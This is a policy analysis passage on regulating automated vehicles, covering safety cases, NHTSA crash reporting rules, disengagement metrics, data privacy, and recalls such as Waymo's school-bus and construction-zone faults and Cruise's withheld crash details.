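Supporters of safety cases answer that certainty about how a vehicle handles a few situations can be of little use. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's commentary, states that no single method of validation is enough for a task as varied as driving. Engineers also know exactly what to prepare for when a test is published. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to control their exhaust fully only during it. An ADS developer could produce a milder version of the same result without cheating,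 by spending more effort on a parked van that appears in the test than on the hundreds of variations that don't.

Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing a range of test conditions and choosing the exact ones on the day of the test. The emergency braking standard does this for speed, and a standard for driving competence could also vary the distance, the lighting and the pedestrian. Manufacturers would still know what they had to achieve. But the range would not cover situations the regulator had not thought of, and those are the main reason for having a safety case.

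Safety cases have also failed, with worse consequences. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and had treated the work as a documentation exercise. An ADS developer under pressure to launch could make the same mistake. Companies do not always volunteer bad news, as Cruise's reticence about its dragging crash showed, and an assessor who sees only the finished argument may not notice what the company left out.

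Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a company in the scheme to withhold safety information or to give false or misleading safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. That should discourage lying, but it doesn't address sincere mistakes like the 15-metre assumption, which only a capable assessor will catch.

Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing when to brake, which makes the system harder to assess. Japan told the UN working group in October that such systems can adapt flexibly and need less detailed maps, but that their decisions are difficult to explain or reproduce and the cause of a crash is difficult to trace. A claim such as "the ADS slows down when a parked vehicle limits its view" is easier to support when engineers can point to the part of the system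 that does it. With a single model, they may have only test results as evidence. This strengthens the case for independent testing, but it also makes it riskier to assume that a model that passes in 900 situations will pass in a new one.

The disputed methods partly overlap. A manufacturer that simulates a million encounters must have a computer mark them against pass criteria, which must be subtle enough to let a car cross a centre line to avoid a child. The UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, as reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, already combined an inspection of the manufacturer's safety approach with specified tests. It prohibited only collisions that were "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so the Alliance's objection to an absolute rule does not apply to it.

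Fixed tests suit situations where the right behaviour is obvious and does not depend on fine detail. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. A simple test with a stationary bus and flashing lights would be quick to write and might have exposed the school bus fault before any child was at risk. Leaving behaviour this basic to an assessor's judgement makes little sense, as does waiting until 2029 for a complete set of tests before requiring the easy ones.

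A regulator also needs a safety case, the developer's wider argument that its vehicle is safe, to assess many hazards, including hidden pedestrians. American law does not rule out requiring one. The Alliance itself distinguishes vehicle safety standards, which must be objective, from other regulations, which can require companies to keep documents and report. NHTSA could consider using such a regulation to require every developer to submit a safety case, without making the company certify that its risks are reasonable. The agency would first need to hire engineers who can find weak assumptions in these documents.

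## Crash reporting and data sharing

A safety case rests partly on predictions, which can be checked only against records from the road. In the parked-van example, the manufacturer would be able to see from its own logs, within months of launch, that its 15-metre assumption was wrong. A regulator can act on this only if the company must hand over the logs or at least report what they contain.

### Four kinds of data

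Regulators collect four kinds of data about automated vehicles, and each answers a different question.

| Data | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | A robotaxi hit a cyclist at a junction in May | What went wrong, and has it happened before? |
| Distance driven | 2 million miles in one county, by type of road | How often do crashes happen? |
| Performance short of a crash | Hard braking, takeovers by a test driver, blocked fire engines | Is there a problem that has not hurt anyone yet? |
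| Recordings from a trip | Speed, braking and sensor data from the seconds before impact | Why did this crash happen? |

Crash reports are the easiest of these to publish and the easiest to misread. The table below compares two invented fleets.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes in a year | 120 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 7.5 |
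| Human drivers' rate on the same roads | 2 | 9 |

Fleet A has eight times as many crashes as Fleet B, but Fleet B's crash rate per mile is two and a half times higher. The last row reverses the order again by comparing each fleet with human drivers on the same roads. A drives mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare, and B drives in a crowded city centre. A crashes 50 per cent more often than people do on its roads, while B crashes about a sixth less often, though with only 15 crashes that difference could be luck.

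Crash counts also mislead over time. If Fleet A drives 80 million miles the next year and has 180 crashes, a newspaper can truthfully report a 50 per cent rise in crashes, although the rate has fallen from 3 to 2.25 per million miles.

The real figures have the same problem. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) and 3,704 involving driver assistance. Yet millions of cars have driver assistance, far more than have an ADS. Companies have to report minor ADS crashes but only serious ones involving driver assistance. A robotaxi also sends its operator detailed data, whereas the maker of a privately owned car may not hear about a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes than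 its competitors for that reason alone.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in 2021 because it had few timely reports of these crashes, and what it received varied from company to company. The order is meant to help NHTSA find possible defects early. It applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 there were 106 of them, including carmakers, robotaxi and truck developers, and suppliers such as Nvidia. Car owners, independent dealers and public agencies do not have to report.

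NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current text, covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by having the system hand back control just before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it.

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice, which can come from a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint. The company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. A vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything if its steering or braking allegedly contributed.

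| Event while the system is on | ADS | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The car knocks over a cyclist, who is unhurt | Within five days | Within five days |
| The car swerves and makes another car hit a pedestrian | Within five days | Within five days |
| A crash leaves the car needing a tow, with no injury or airbag deployment | Within five days | No report |
| The car hits a post and does $600 of damage | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
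| Another driver scrapes the stationary car and does $600 of damage | No report | No report |
| The car blocks a fire engine without touching it | No report | No report |

A company must also report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital or deploys an airbag. If important details of such a crash change, the company must send an update by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

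NHTSA publishes the reports every month as downloadable files. They include the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, the month and the type of road. They also include the company's account of what happened, unless the company has claimed that part of it is confidential.

#### What changed in 2025

The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 extended that deadline to the present five days. It also introduced the $1,000 damage threshold, with exceptions for a vehicle that hits something or crashes alone. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes, or duplicate a report that another company has already filed.

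For driver assistance, the amendment ended the requirement to report crashes whose only trigger for reporting was that a vehicle needed a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised its narrower scope and the failure to address underreporting. Most of the procedural changes seem harmless, since a form that reports no crashes is of little use to an investigator. The tow-away change loses more information, because a car can leave the road and be badly damaged without setting off an airbag. It also makes trends harder to follow, as a fall in reports after June 2025 may only reflect the new thresholds.

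#### What has happened since

NHTSA has kept the 2025 version of its crash-reporting order. In March 2026 it invited comments on continuing the collection for three more years. Most of the fourteen comments supported the extension but proposed changes. Some, including Consumer Reports (2026), raised concerns about how the order defines notice and what the public can see. On 26 May the agency announced that it would make no changes for now. In September, Fischer wrote that crash-reporting obligations remained fully in force.

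NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation. The order lasts three years from April 2025, so companies' duty to report will end in April 2028 unless the agency finishes the regulation or extends the order again.

NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order because it uses the order as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for some faults, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus, which can be investigated without knowing the fleet's mileage. But a defect can also appear as a high crash rate, such as rear-end collisions happening twice as often as they should, and without mileage NHTSA may not see a reason to investigate.

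### Why takeovers are a poor score

The best-known measure of performance other than crashes is the disengagement, when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control. For about a decade, California required companies to report their disengagements and miles driven every year, and journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. In 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or about one every 96,000 miles, while Waymo reported about one every 17,000. Cruise looked safer by this measure, but it lost its California permits the following year.

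The number of takeovers depends heavily on what companies tell their drivers. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles with equally good software, and each fleet's drivers have to prevent five crashes. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 100 times. The other tells them to wait until the danger is obvious, and they do so ten times. The second company's score is ten times better, although its software is no safer and its testing is more dangerous.

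A company can also improve its score by testing on empty roads. Once nobody is in the driver's seat, there are no takeovers of this kind to count.

Takeovers are still useful if someone examines them one by one. Engineers can replay each one in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. In the example, both companies would then report five likely crashes, if their simulations were accurate and they reported the results honestly. California's new reports of system failures are better suited to this kind of review than to a ranking.

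NHTSA's planned competence standard may produce better measures of safety. According to the rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency intends to identify measures that predict safety outcomes as well as ones that track them. Hard braking, for example, would have to be tested against later crashes before anyone could rely on it to predict them.

### What the federal advisory committee recommended

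The most detailed American advice on this subject comes from the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024), whose members included executives from Waymo and Aurora, a fire chief, a Teamsters representative, a Consumer Reports researcher and the deputy director of California's DMV. The committee identified nine problems with data and made thirteen recommendations, which fall into four groups.

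| Purpose | Problems | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Help states and cities | No agreed minimum performance or federal plan for working with them; too little staff, skill and money | Train their regulators; help them interpret safety findings; pay for them to take part in deciding what data to collect |
| Make fair comparisons | Methods that assume a human driver; figures on human driving that are too coarse | Develop new methods with outside advisers; fund independent studies; collect detailed data on human driving; learn from aviation and public transport |
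| Gather evidence | Too little public data on ADS; costly and duplicated reporting; no guidelines on what to keep | Document early deployments; support wider data collection; update the Standing General Order |
| Share it safely | Risks to personal privacy; risks to intellectual property | Adopt principles for collecting and publishing data; build easier public platforms; release federal research and crash findings faster |

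The advice on human driving is the most valuable part. The committee wanted the department to publish figures by county, class of road and class of vehicle, and to make states' crash records more consistent, especially for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Without such figures, nobody could fill in the last row of the table that compares Fleets A and B. The figures and better records would also help road safety researchers, whatever happens to automated vehicles.

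Besides crash rates, the committee proposed studying whether people switch to automated vehicles from buses or walking, whether total traffic grows, and whether the risks fall unevenly by age, disability or income. These studies would help show whether automated vehicles make the roads safer overall. The committee also noted that experts had not agreed on the best methods, and the Congressional Research Service still found no consensus in March 2026.

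The members had "diverse concerns" about the Standing General Order and settled on a process. They asked NHTSA to consult widely, separate the requirements for ADS and driver assistance, reconsider which data to collect, review its redactions and publish regular analyses. They pointed out that crash rates cannot be calculated from the order's data because it leaves out mileage, but they did not tell NHTSA to require it. The agency received similar suggestions in the 2026 comments. It still does not collect mileage, though it has promised to consider clearer ways of presenting the data.

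#### The members' separate comments

Four members added comments on automated driving that are more direct than the joint text. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued that mandatory reporting is fairer than voluntary reporting because careful companies benefit from accurate comparison. Her argument is persuasive because, if only some companies publish their figures, readers cannot tell whether the others have something to hide or are just following cautious legal advice.

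Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, praised the suggestion that NHTSA consider mileage. She also thought that a recently published set of best practices had made much progress towards an agreed method. Waymo has an interest in this, since it drives many miles and its published rates are good. It is still striking that the agency has turned down data a leading operator is willing to report.

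Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology blamed hype and a lack of transparency for unacceptable burdens on states, local communities and emergency crews. He called for a safety culture like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation is only partly comparable. Airlines share safety data on the understanding that regulators will mostly use it to prevent accidents rather than to punish, whereas NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects that could lead to recalls.

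Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor and the committee's vice chair, thinks reporting standards should be equivalent for automated and conventional driving and higher than they are now. He sees a dilemma because the standards are easier to raise for automated driving. He would like the department to collect information on every vehicle crash. Since that is unlikely, he is reluctantly inclined to support higher standards for automated vehicles alone, although this could delay their benefits.

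### Reporting under the UN rules, in Britain and in California

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer monitors its vehicles in use, compares what happens with what its safety case predicted, and reports to the approval authority. It reports serious events promptly and fleet performance periodically. The authority can therefore learn that an assumption was wrong before anyone is hurt, which it could not learn from crash reports. But the manufacturer does most of the analysis, and the reports go to officials, so the public may learn less than it does from NHTSA's monthly files.

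Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require a company to collect and share safety data as a condition of authorisation. Regulations have yet to specify which data companies must provide, and this will affect how much the government can include in its annual report. Operators of the early passenger pilots must publish reports on their services, including how they protect passengers and serve older and disabled people. Readers will be able to compare operators' safety only if the government also requires operators to report crashes and mileage in the same way.

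California collects more data than NHTSA on problems that don't involve a collision. Its 2026 rules cover system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage. A stalled robotaxi that delays an ambulance can therefore appear in state records but not in federal records. The advisory committee found that the federal department did not collect data on most incidents in which automated vehicles interfered with emergency crews, such as by driving over fire hoses or into closed streets.

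One drawback of a state system is that companies operating in several states may have to report the same event in several formats. NHTSA told commenters that it encourages states to align their requirements with the federal ones where the two overlap. Alignment would save work on crash reports, but there is no federal format for reporting that a vehicle blocked an ambulance.

### Public access and trade secrets

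Under the Standing General Order, a company can claim that three items are confidential: the system's version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Once a company files a proper claim, NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. Tesla used such claims to withhold its accounts of early robotaxi crashes in Texas.

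The written account of a crash may contain a trade secret, such as how the software weighs conflicting signals from two sensors. But a bystander could see most of what a reader needs, and a sentence like "The car turned left and hit a cyclist who was going straight on" contains nothing a competitor could copy. The order already tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection.

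The claim about the operational design domain is harder to defend. Saying whether a vehicle was inside its domain when it crashed reveals little about the technology but matters a great deal to the public. A crash outside the domain suggests that the vehicle failed to detect that it was outside its limits, while one inside it suggests that the ADS could not handle conditions it was designed for. NHTSA could publish this answer by default and still let companies protect the technical details.

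In 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application, including how its cars handle certain emergencies and how it analyses collisions, and a judge sided with Waymo. Some secrecy may help safety, because companies might write less candid applications if competitors could read them. The case for publishing outcomes, such as crashes, mileage and blocked roads, is stronger than the case for publishing engineering methods.

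### Investigation and passengers' privacy

A robotaxi records the people inside it, the people it passes and the places it goes. Police in San Francisco and in Arizona's Maricopa County have already used search warrants to obtain video from automated vehicles, sometimes for crimes that didn't involve the car. Flannagan asked whether a robotaxi company would have to report passengers who break the law, and urged the department to answer such questions before someone abuses the data.

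To protect privacy, NHTSA removes personal information and the last six digits of each vehicle's identification number from its published files, and gives the month of a crash but not the day. This makes passengers harder to identify, but it also hides patterns. A road engineer would need the exact place, day and time to see, for example, that five crashes happened at one junction on school mornings. The advisory committee singled out the combination of place, day and time as particularly important.

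NHTSA says federal law bars it from releasing confidential or personal information to third parties, including state governments, so it cannot compromise by giving engineers the full record and the public a less detailed one. Unless Congress changes the law, states that want exact locations must collect them themselves.

RAND's guide for policymakers treated data ownership and privacy as unsettled. It advised lawmakers to consider who should control a vehicle's data, what the vehicle should store, and who should have access and for what purposes. Congress partly answered the ownership question in 2015, when it made the data in a car's event recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. This protects private motorists but not robotaxi passengers, because the company usually owns the car.

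Limits on how crash data may be used are therefore more useful than rules about who owns it. Investigators usually need data from the half-minute before a collision but not the passenger's pickup address, so a rule could allow access to the first without a further request and require a court order for the second. European Union law goes further for event data recorders. It bars them from storing information that could identify the vehicle or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. This gives strong privacy, but an anonymous record is of little help in deciding who caused a particular crash.

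### What vehicles record and how long companies keep it

An event data recorder stores readings such as speed, braking and seat belt use from the moments around a crash. American rules long required only five seconds of data before impact, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second. It proposed further amendments in November 2025 after receiving petitions for reconsideration (NHTSA, *Event Data Recorders*, 2025).

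The longer period matters for automated vehicles. Uber's system detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her in Tempe, so a five-second record would have missed the first detection. Even a 20-second record of speed and braking would not have shown how the software had classified her, which investigators learned from Uber's own logs. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off or asks the driver to take over. Those records can establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but not what the software detected.

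Companies cannot keep all the sensor data their cars produce. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 produced one terabyte an hour and drove ten hours a day, the fleet would produce 10,000 terabytes a day and about 12 million in 39 months. A log of when the ADS was on, where the car was and whether it detected a collision would take up a tiny fraction of that.

The English and Scottish Law Commissions recommended keeping the data needed for insurance claims for 39 months. Injured people in Britain generally have three years to begin a claim, and the extra three months allow time for the company to hear about it. If the period were shorter, the company could delete the evidence while a claim was still possible. But a 39-month log of locations shows where someone lives, works and worships, so the Commissions' advice needs to be paired with strict limits on access.

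The American committee also reported that there were no detailed guidelines on which data companies must retain. It expected future vehicle standards to help but proposed no retention period of its own. A sensible rule would set different periods for different data. Companies could keep the small log for the full 39 months, keep detailed sensor data for every reported crash and serious near miss, and delete routine footage within days. They would have to save the detailed data automatically, since a complaint might arrive after they had deleted the routine footage.

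### The cost of fuller reporting

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the Standing General Order, down from 31,319 under the earlier version. Each report takes about two hours, shared between an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. The total equals the work of roughly eleven full-time employees, spread over more than a hundred companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the Texas Department of Transportation and others raised concerns about the estimates, but even double the figure would be modest for this industry.

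Reporting mileage would add little work. If each of the 67 companies that report ADS crashes spent eight hours a quarter preparing mileage figures by county and road type, that would add 2,144 hours a year, less than a fifth of the hours NHTSA saved with its 2025 changes. Robotaxi operators already track every car, so the extra work is a weak reason to leave mileage out for them. It is a better reason for driver assistance, because some older cars cannot transmit data to their makers showing when the system was on.

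If companies had to report every near miss, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles would have 100,000 events to report each year. At two hours each, those reports would take ten times as long as all the reports companies file now. Officials would also have to define a near miss precisely, or the company with the broadest definition would look the most dangerous. It would make more sense for companies to submit automatically compiled totals and file individual reports only for serious events, such as driving into a fire scene.

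Members of Congress have proposed two different approaches to crash reporting. Representative Kevin Mullin's bill would write the existing crash reporting requirements into law and add reports of mileage, collisions that injure people outside the vehicle, and unplanned stoppages, according to his office's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace the Standing General Order with a national database. Its January draft required manufacturers to report serious ADS crashes and, for at least five years, to report their mileage every quarter, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

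The version that Representative Latta introduced in February gives companies 30 days after a crash, or ten days after they learn of it, to report it, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. Companies now report serious crashes to NHTSA within five days of learning of them. In testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) objected that it required less crash reporting than the current order, let manufacturers hide the details and left out incidents that were not crashes.

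The administration also wants more data sharing in principle. Secretary Duffy's July letter on transport legislation called for "national data-sharing initiatives", according to Holland & Knight, but it is unclear from that phrase whether they would include data on mileage or blocked roads.

The SELF DRIVE draft would have given state and local agencies access to the database but barred them from requiring crash reports that the database already covered. That would spare companies duplicate work. States would still need reports on stalled cars and obstructed emergency crews, so any law that limits state reporting should clearly preserve their power to require them.

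## Correcting faults after introduction

Crash reports and complaints protect people only if somebody can act on them. A regulator that allows automated vehicles on the road before anyone can prove they are safe expects to find faults later and correct them before they hurt many people. Waymo's trouble with school buses and roadworks in 2025 and 2026 is the fullest test so far of whether this approach works.

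### Who holds which power

The British column describes the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, most of which is not yet in force.

| Tool | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a possible fault | NHTSA and state permit agencies | The Secretary of State for Transport |
| Investigating to learn lessons | National Transportation Safety Board | Inspectors whom the Secretary of State appoints |
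| Recall | The company, or NHTSA by order | The company, under the eye of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency |
| Software correction | The company; NHTSA can question it afterwards | The company; the Secretary of State can demand it |
| Limits on where vehicles drive | States with permits, such as California | The Secretary of State |
| Fines | NHTSA and some state agencies | The Secretary of State |
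| Suspending permission | States with permits | The Secretary of State |

Under American law, a company that decides its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA, explain the fault and correct it free of charge. If the fault is in software and the company owns every car, it can complete the recall by having the cars download an update, without taking them to a garage.

NHTSA's defect investigators start with a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to an engineering analysis and then an order to recall. The agency must hear the company's side before it issues an order, and the company can challenge the order in court, so in practice most recalls happen with the company's agreement. If NHTSA doubts that a recall worked, it opens a recall query.

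This process is slow, and NHTSA cannot order an ordinary robotaxi fleet to stay off the freeway while it investigates. It can impose such limits only on vehicles that need an exemption, such as Zoox's.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and it is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up buses, and in August 2025 the two requirements conflicted.

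In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports that a software release dated 20 August changed how the automated driving system (ADS) predicted what other road users would do. The company says that afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as an obstacle to the bus and drive on to clear the way. It dates the first known event to 22 September.

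On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. There was no crash, so the Standing General Order did not require a report, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the news. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October, the agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done this before. (When a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, a crash report did prompt the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).)

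Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company sent a software correction to every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided to treat the correction as a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The report Waymo filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

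By then, Austin's school district had sent Waymo a list of 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", in a letter quoted by Government Technology. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reported five violations in November and another on 1 December.

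The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA sent its formal questions on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo's cars were still running at school time on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 that morning, one stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).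 The Board is still determining the probable cause and intends to issue recommendations.

Waymo had recalled its cars to correct a rule about giving way. The January failure happened because a person gave the car a wrong answer, but it posed the same danger to a child crossing the road.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had come after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The last car had received the update almost a year before the query opened. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since schools close for much of the summer and a citation depends on somebody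 recording the violation. The fleet's own record of every stopped school bus it met, and how many it passed, would be better evidence.

### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a planned ramp closure into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its field safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures.

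Despite this improvement, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

The safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so a recent update apparently did not cause the fault.

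It was Waymo's third recall in just over six months. The company had reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

Waymo handled the construction-zone problem better than the school-bus problem because it stopped the risky driving while engineers looked for the cause. Freeway passengers lost about five weeks of service. Austin's schools had asked for a similar limit for a few hours a day, but the January incident shows that they did not get it. In both cases, Waymo largely decided whether to limit service. Until 2026, Texas did not require an authorisation that the state could restrict or suspend.

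NHTSA's follow-up procedure also dates from when vehicles were repaired in garages. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency asked for eight quarterly and three annual progress reports. Such reports traditionally count how many vehicles have been repaired, but all the affected vehicles had been repaired by 29 June. The agency would learn more from reports on whether any of them had entered a construction zone since.

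Correcting faults quickly matters more as fleets grow. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the last software update. A fault that appears once in a million miles would have appeared about 16 times. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000, ten times NHTSA's estimate of the number of vehicles affected in October 2025. At the same mileage per car, the same fault would appear about 160 times in eight weeks.

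Correction after introduction is a reasonable way to deal with rare faults that nobody could have foreseen, but it is a poor substitute for testing beforehand how vehicles handle easily foreseeable hazards, such as stopped school buses and coned-off lanes.

### What Cruise left out

Waymo reported its faults, though it was slow to call them defects. After its San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, Cruise withheld the most important fact, that the robotaxi had dragged the injured pedestrian.

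Cruise staff met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, and some of them already knew about the dragging. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired to review its conduct, the staff meant to play the full video rather than explain what it showed. A poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end of the video, and nobody described it to them. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the complete footage on 13 October.

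On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it judged the cars unsafe and the company's account misleading. The state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the passenger service and later fined Cruise $112,500. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

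The federal response took longer. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports under the Standing General Order, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report on its operations in more detail. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000.

The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that was losing billions. The suspension, which came within 22 days, hurt the company far more. Only the state could impose it, which is a strong argument for leaving states that power in any preemption law until a federal agency has it too.

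### Investigation without blame

The English and Scottish Law Commissions had considered this problem before the Cruise crash. Prosecuting a human driver for a mistake may make that person more careful. A mistake by an ADS is likely to recur in every vehicle that runs the same software, so finding the cause matters more than punishing someone for one occurrence. People who fear punishment also tend to withhold what they know.

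In their 2022 report, the Commissions recommended a specialist unit to investigate the most serious collisions, similar to the branches that investigate air, rail and marine accidents. For everyday infractions, they proposed a regulator with sanctions ranging from informal warnings to withdrawal of authorisation, whereas prosecutors can only decide whether to charge a driver.

The Act adopted both ideas. Its statutory inspectors can enter premises and demand evidence, but their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. The Secretary of State holds the power to sanction the company responsible for the vehicle.

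Suppose a city changes the hours of a bus lane, and one model of automated car keeps driving in it. The Secretary of State could:

- issue a compliance notice that gives the company a date by which to stop it;
- issue a redress notice that makes the company put right any loss or inconvenience;
- fine the company, up to a limit that regulations will set;
- vary the authorisation, for example to keep the cars out of the city centre;
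- suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Misusing a bus lane would hardly justify more than the first of these measures. If the cars were failing to stop at pedestrian crossings, a regulator could start with suspension. American regulators together have most of the same powers, but NHTSA has few options between a warning letter and a recall, and a state that doesn't issue permits has almost none of these powers.

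Even under a "no blame" scheme, an engineer who tells an inspector about a bad assumption may worry that the officials who can fine the company will hear of it. The scheme needs some separation between inspectors and those officials, but not so much that the Secretary of State leaves a known hazard on the road. It also cannot excuse a company that withholds safety information, as Cruise did, so the Act makes this a crime.

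All of this is untested. Until the full system is in force, the early passenger pilots run under permits that the government can suspend or withdraw.

### Tickets for a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo vehicle for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because state law at the time assumed a human driver for moving violations. Parking tickets, however, go to a vehicle's owner, and Waymo received 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024.

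Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company behind an automated vehicle. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend its permit, though the notice itself carries no fine. Arizona and Texas already let police cite the company. California's notice is probably more useful because it can affect the permit, whereas a fine of a few hundred dollars will not change how a robotaxi company writes software.

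Traffic violations also matter at federal level, because when an ADS runs a red light, the fault lies in the vehicle's equipment rather than with a human driver. According to Fischer's summary of the department's September 2026 strategy, a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. NHTSA had already applied this reasoning in the school bus case, where it opened an investigation over "traffic safety violations" before anyone had been hurt.

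In the United States, NHTSA must also show that the violation reflects a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, which it might never be able to do for a robotaxi that regularly stops in a bus lane. In Britain, the violation itself can be grounds for a sanction. The British approach is better suited to minor, persistent violations, but it also exposes companies to action over trivial lapses if officials use the power without judgement.

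### Emergency scenes

The federal Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee gave the most attention to fire crews, police and paramedics. It found in December 2024 that most of their encounters with driverless cars had gone smoothly. But crews had also reported cars that blocked fire stations, ignored flares and hazard tape, failed to yield to sirens and kept trying to enter closed areas.

Poor communication made the problem worse. Firefighters could not tell from a distance whether a stopped car was about to move, and sometimes had to climb inside to speak to a remote human adviser, who might not be able to hear them. During power cuts and heavy phone use, the cars could lose contact with their advisers and stop in dangerous places.

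The committee thought an automated vehicle should generally respond to a police officer's signals as an attentive, unimpaired human driver would. It did not draft rules to bring this about. It advised the department to develop a workplan with crews and companies, which would look into:

- how to measure the way vehicles respond to lights, sirens and hand signals;
- how crews can see a vehicle's status from a distance, tell one operator's cars from another's, and speak to someone who can direct the car;
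- how a car or its operator can check that an instruction comes from a genuine official;
- digital tools for closing an area to automated vehicles;
- training and performance standards for the companies' own staff;
- regular meetings at which crews describe new problems to developers.

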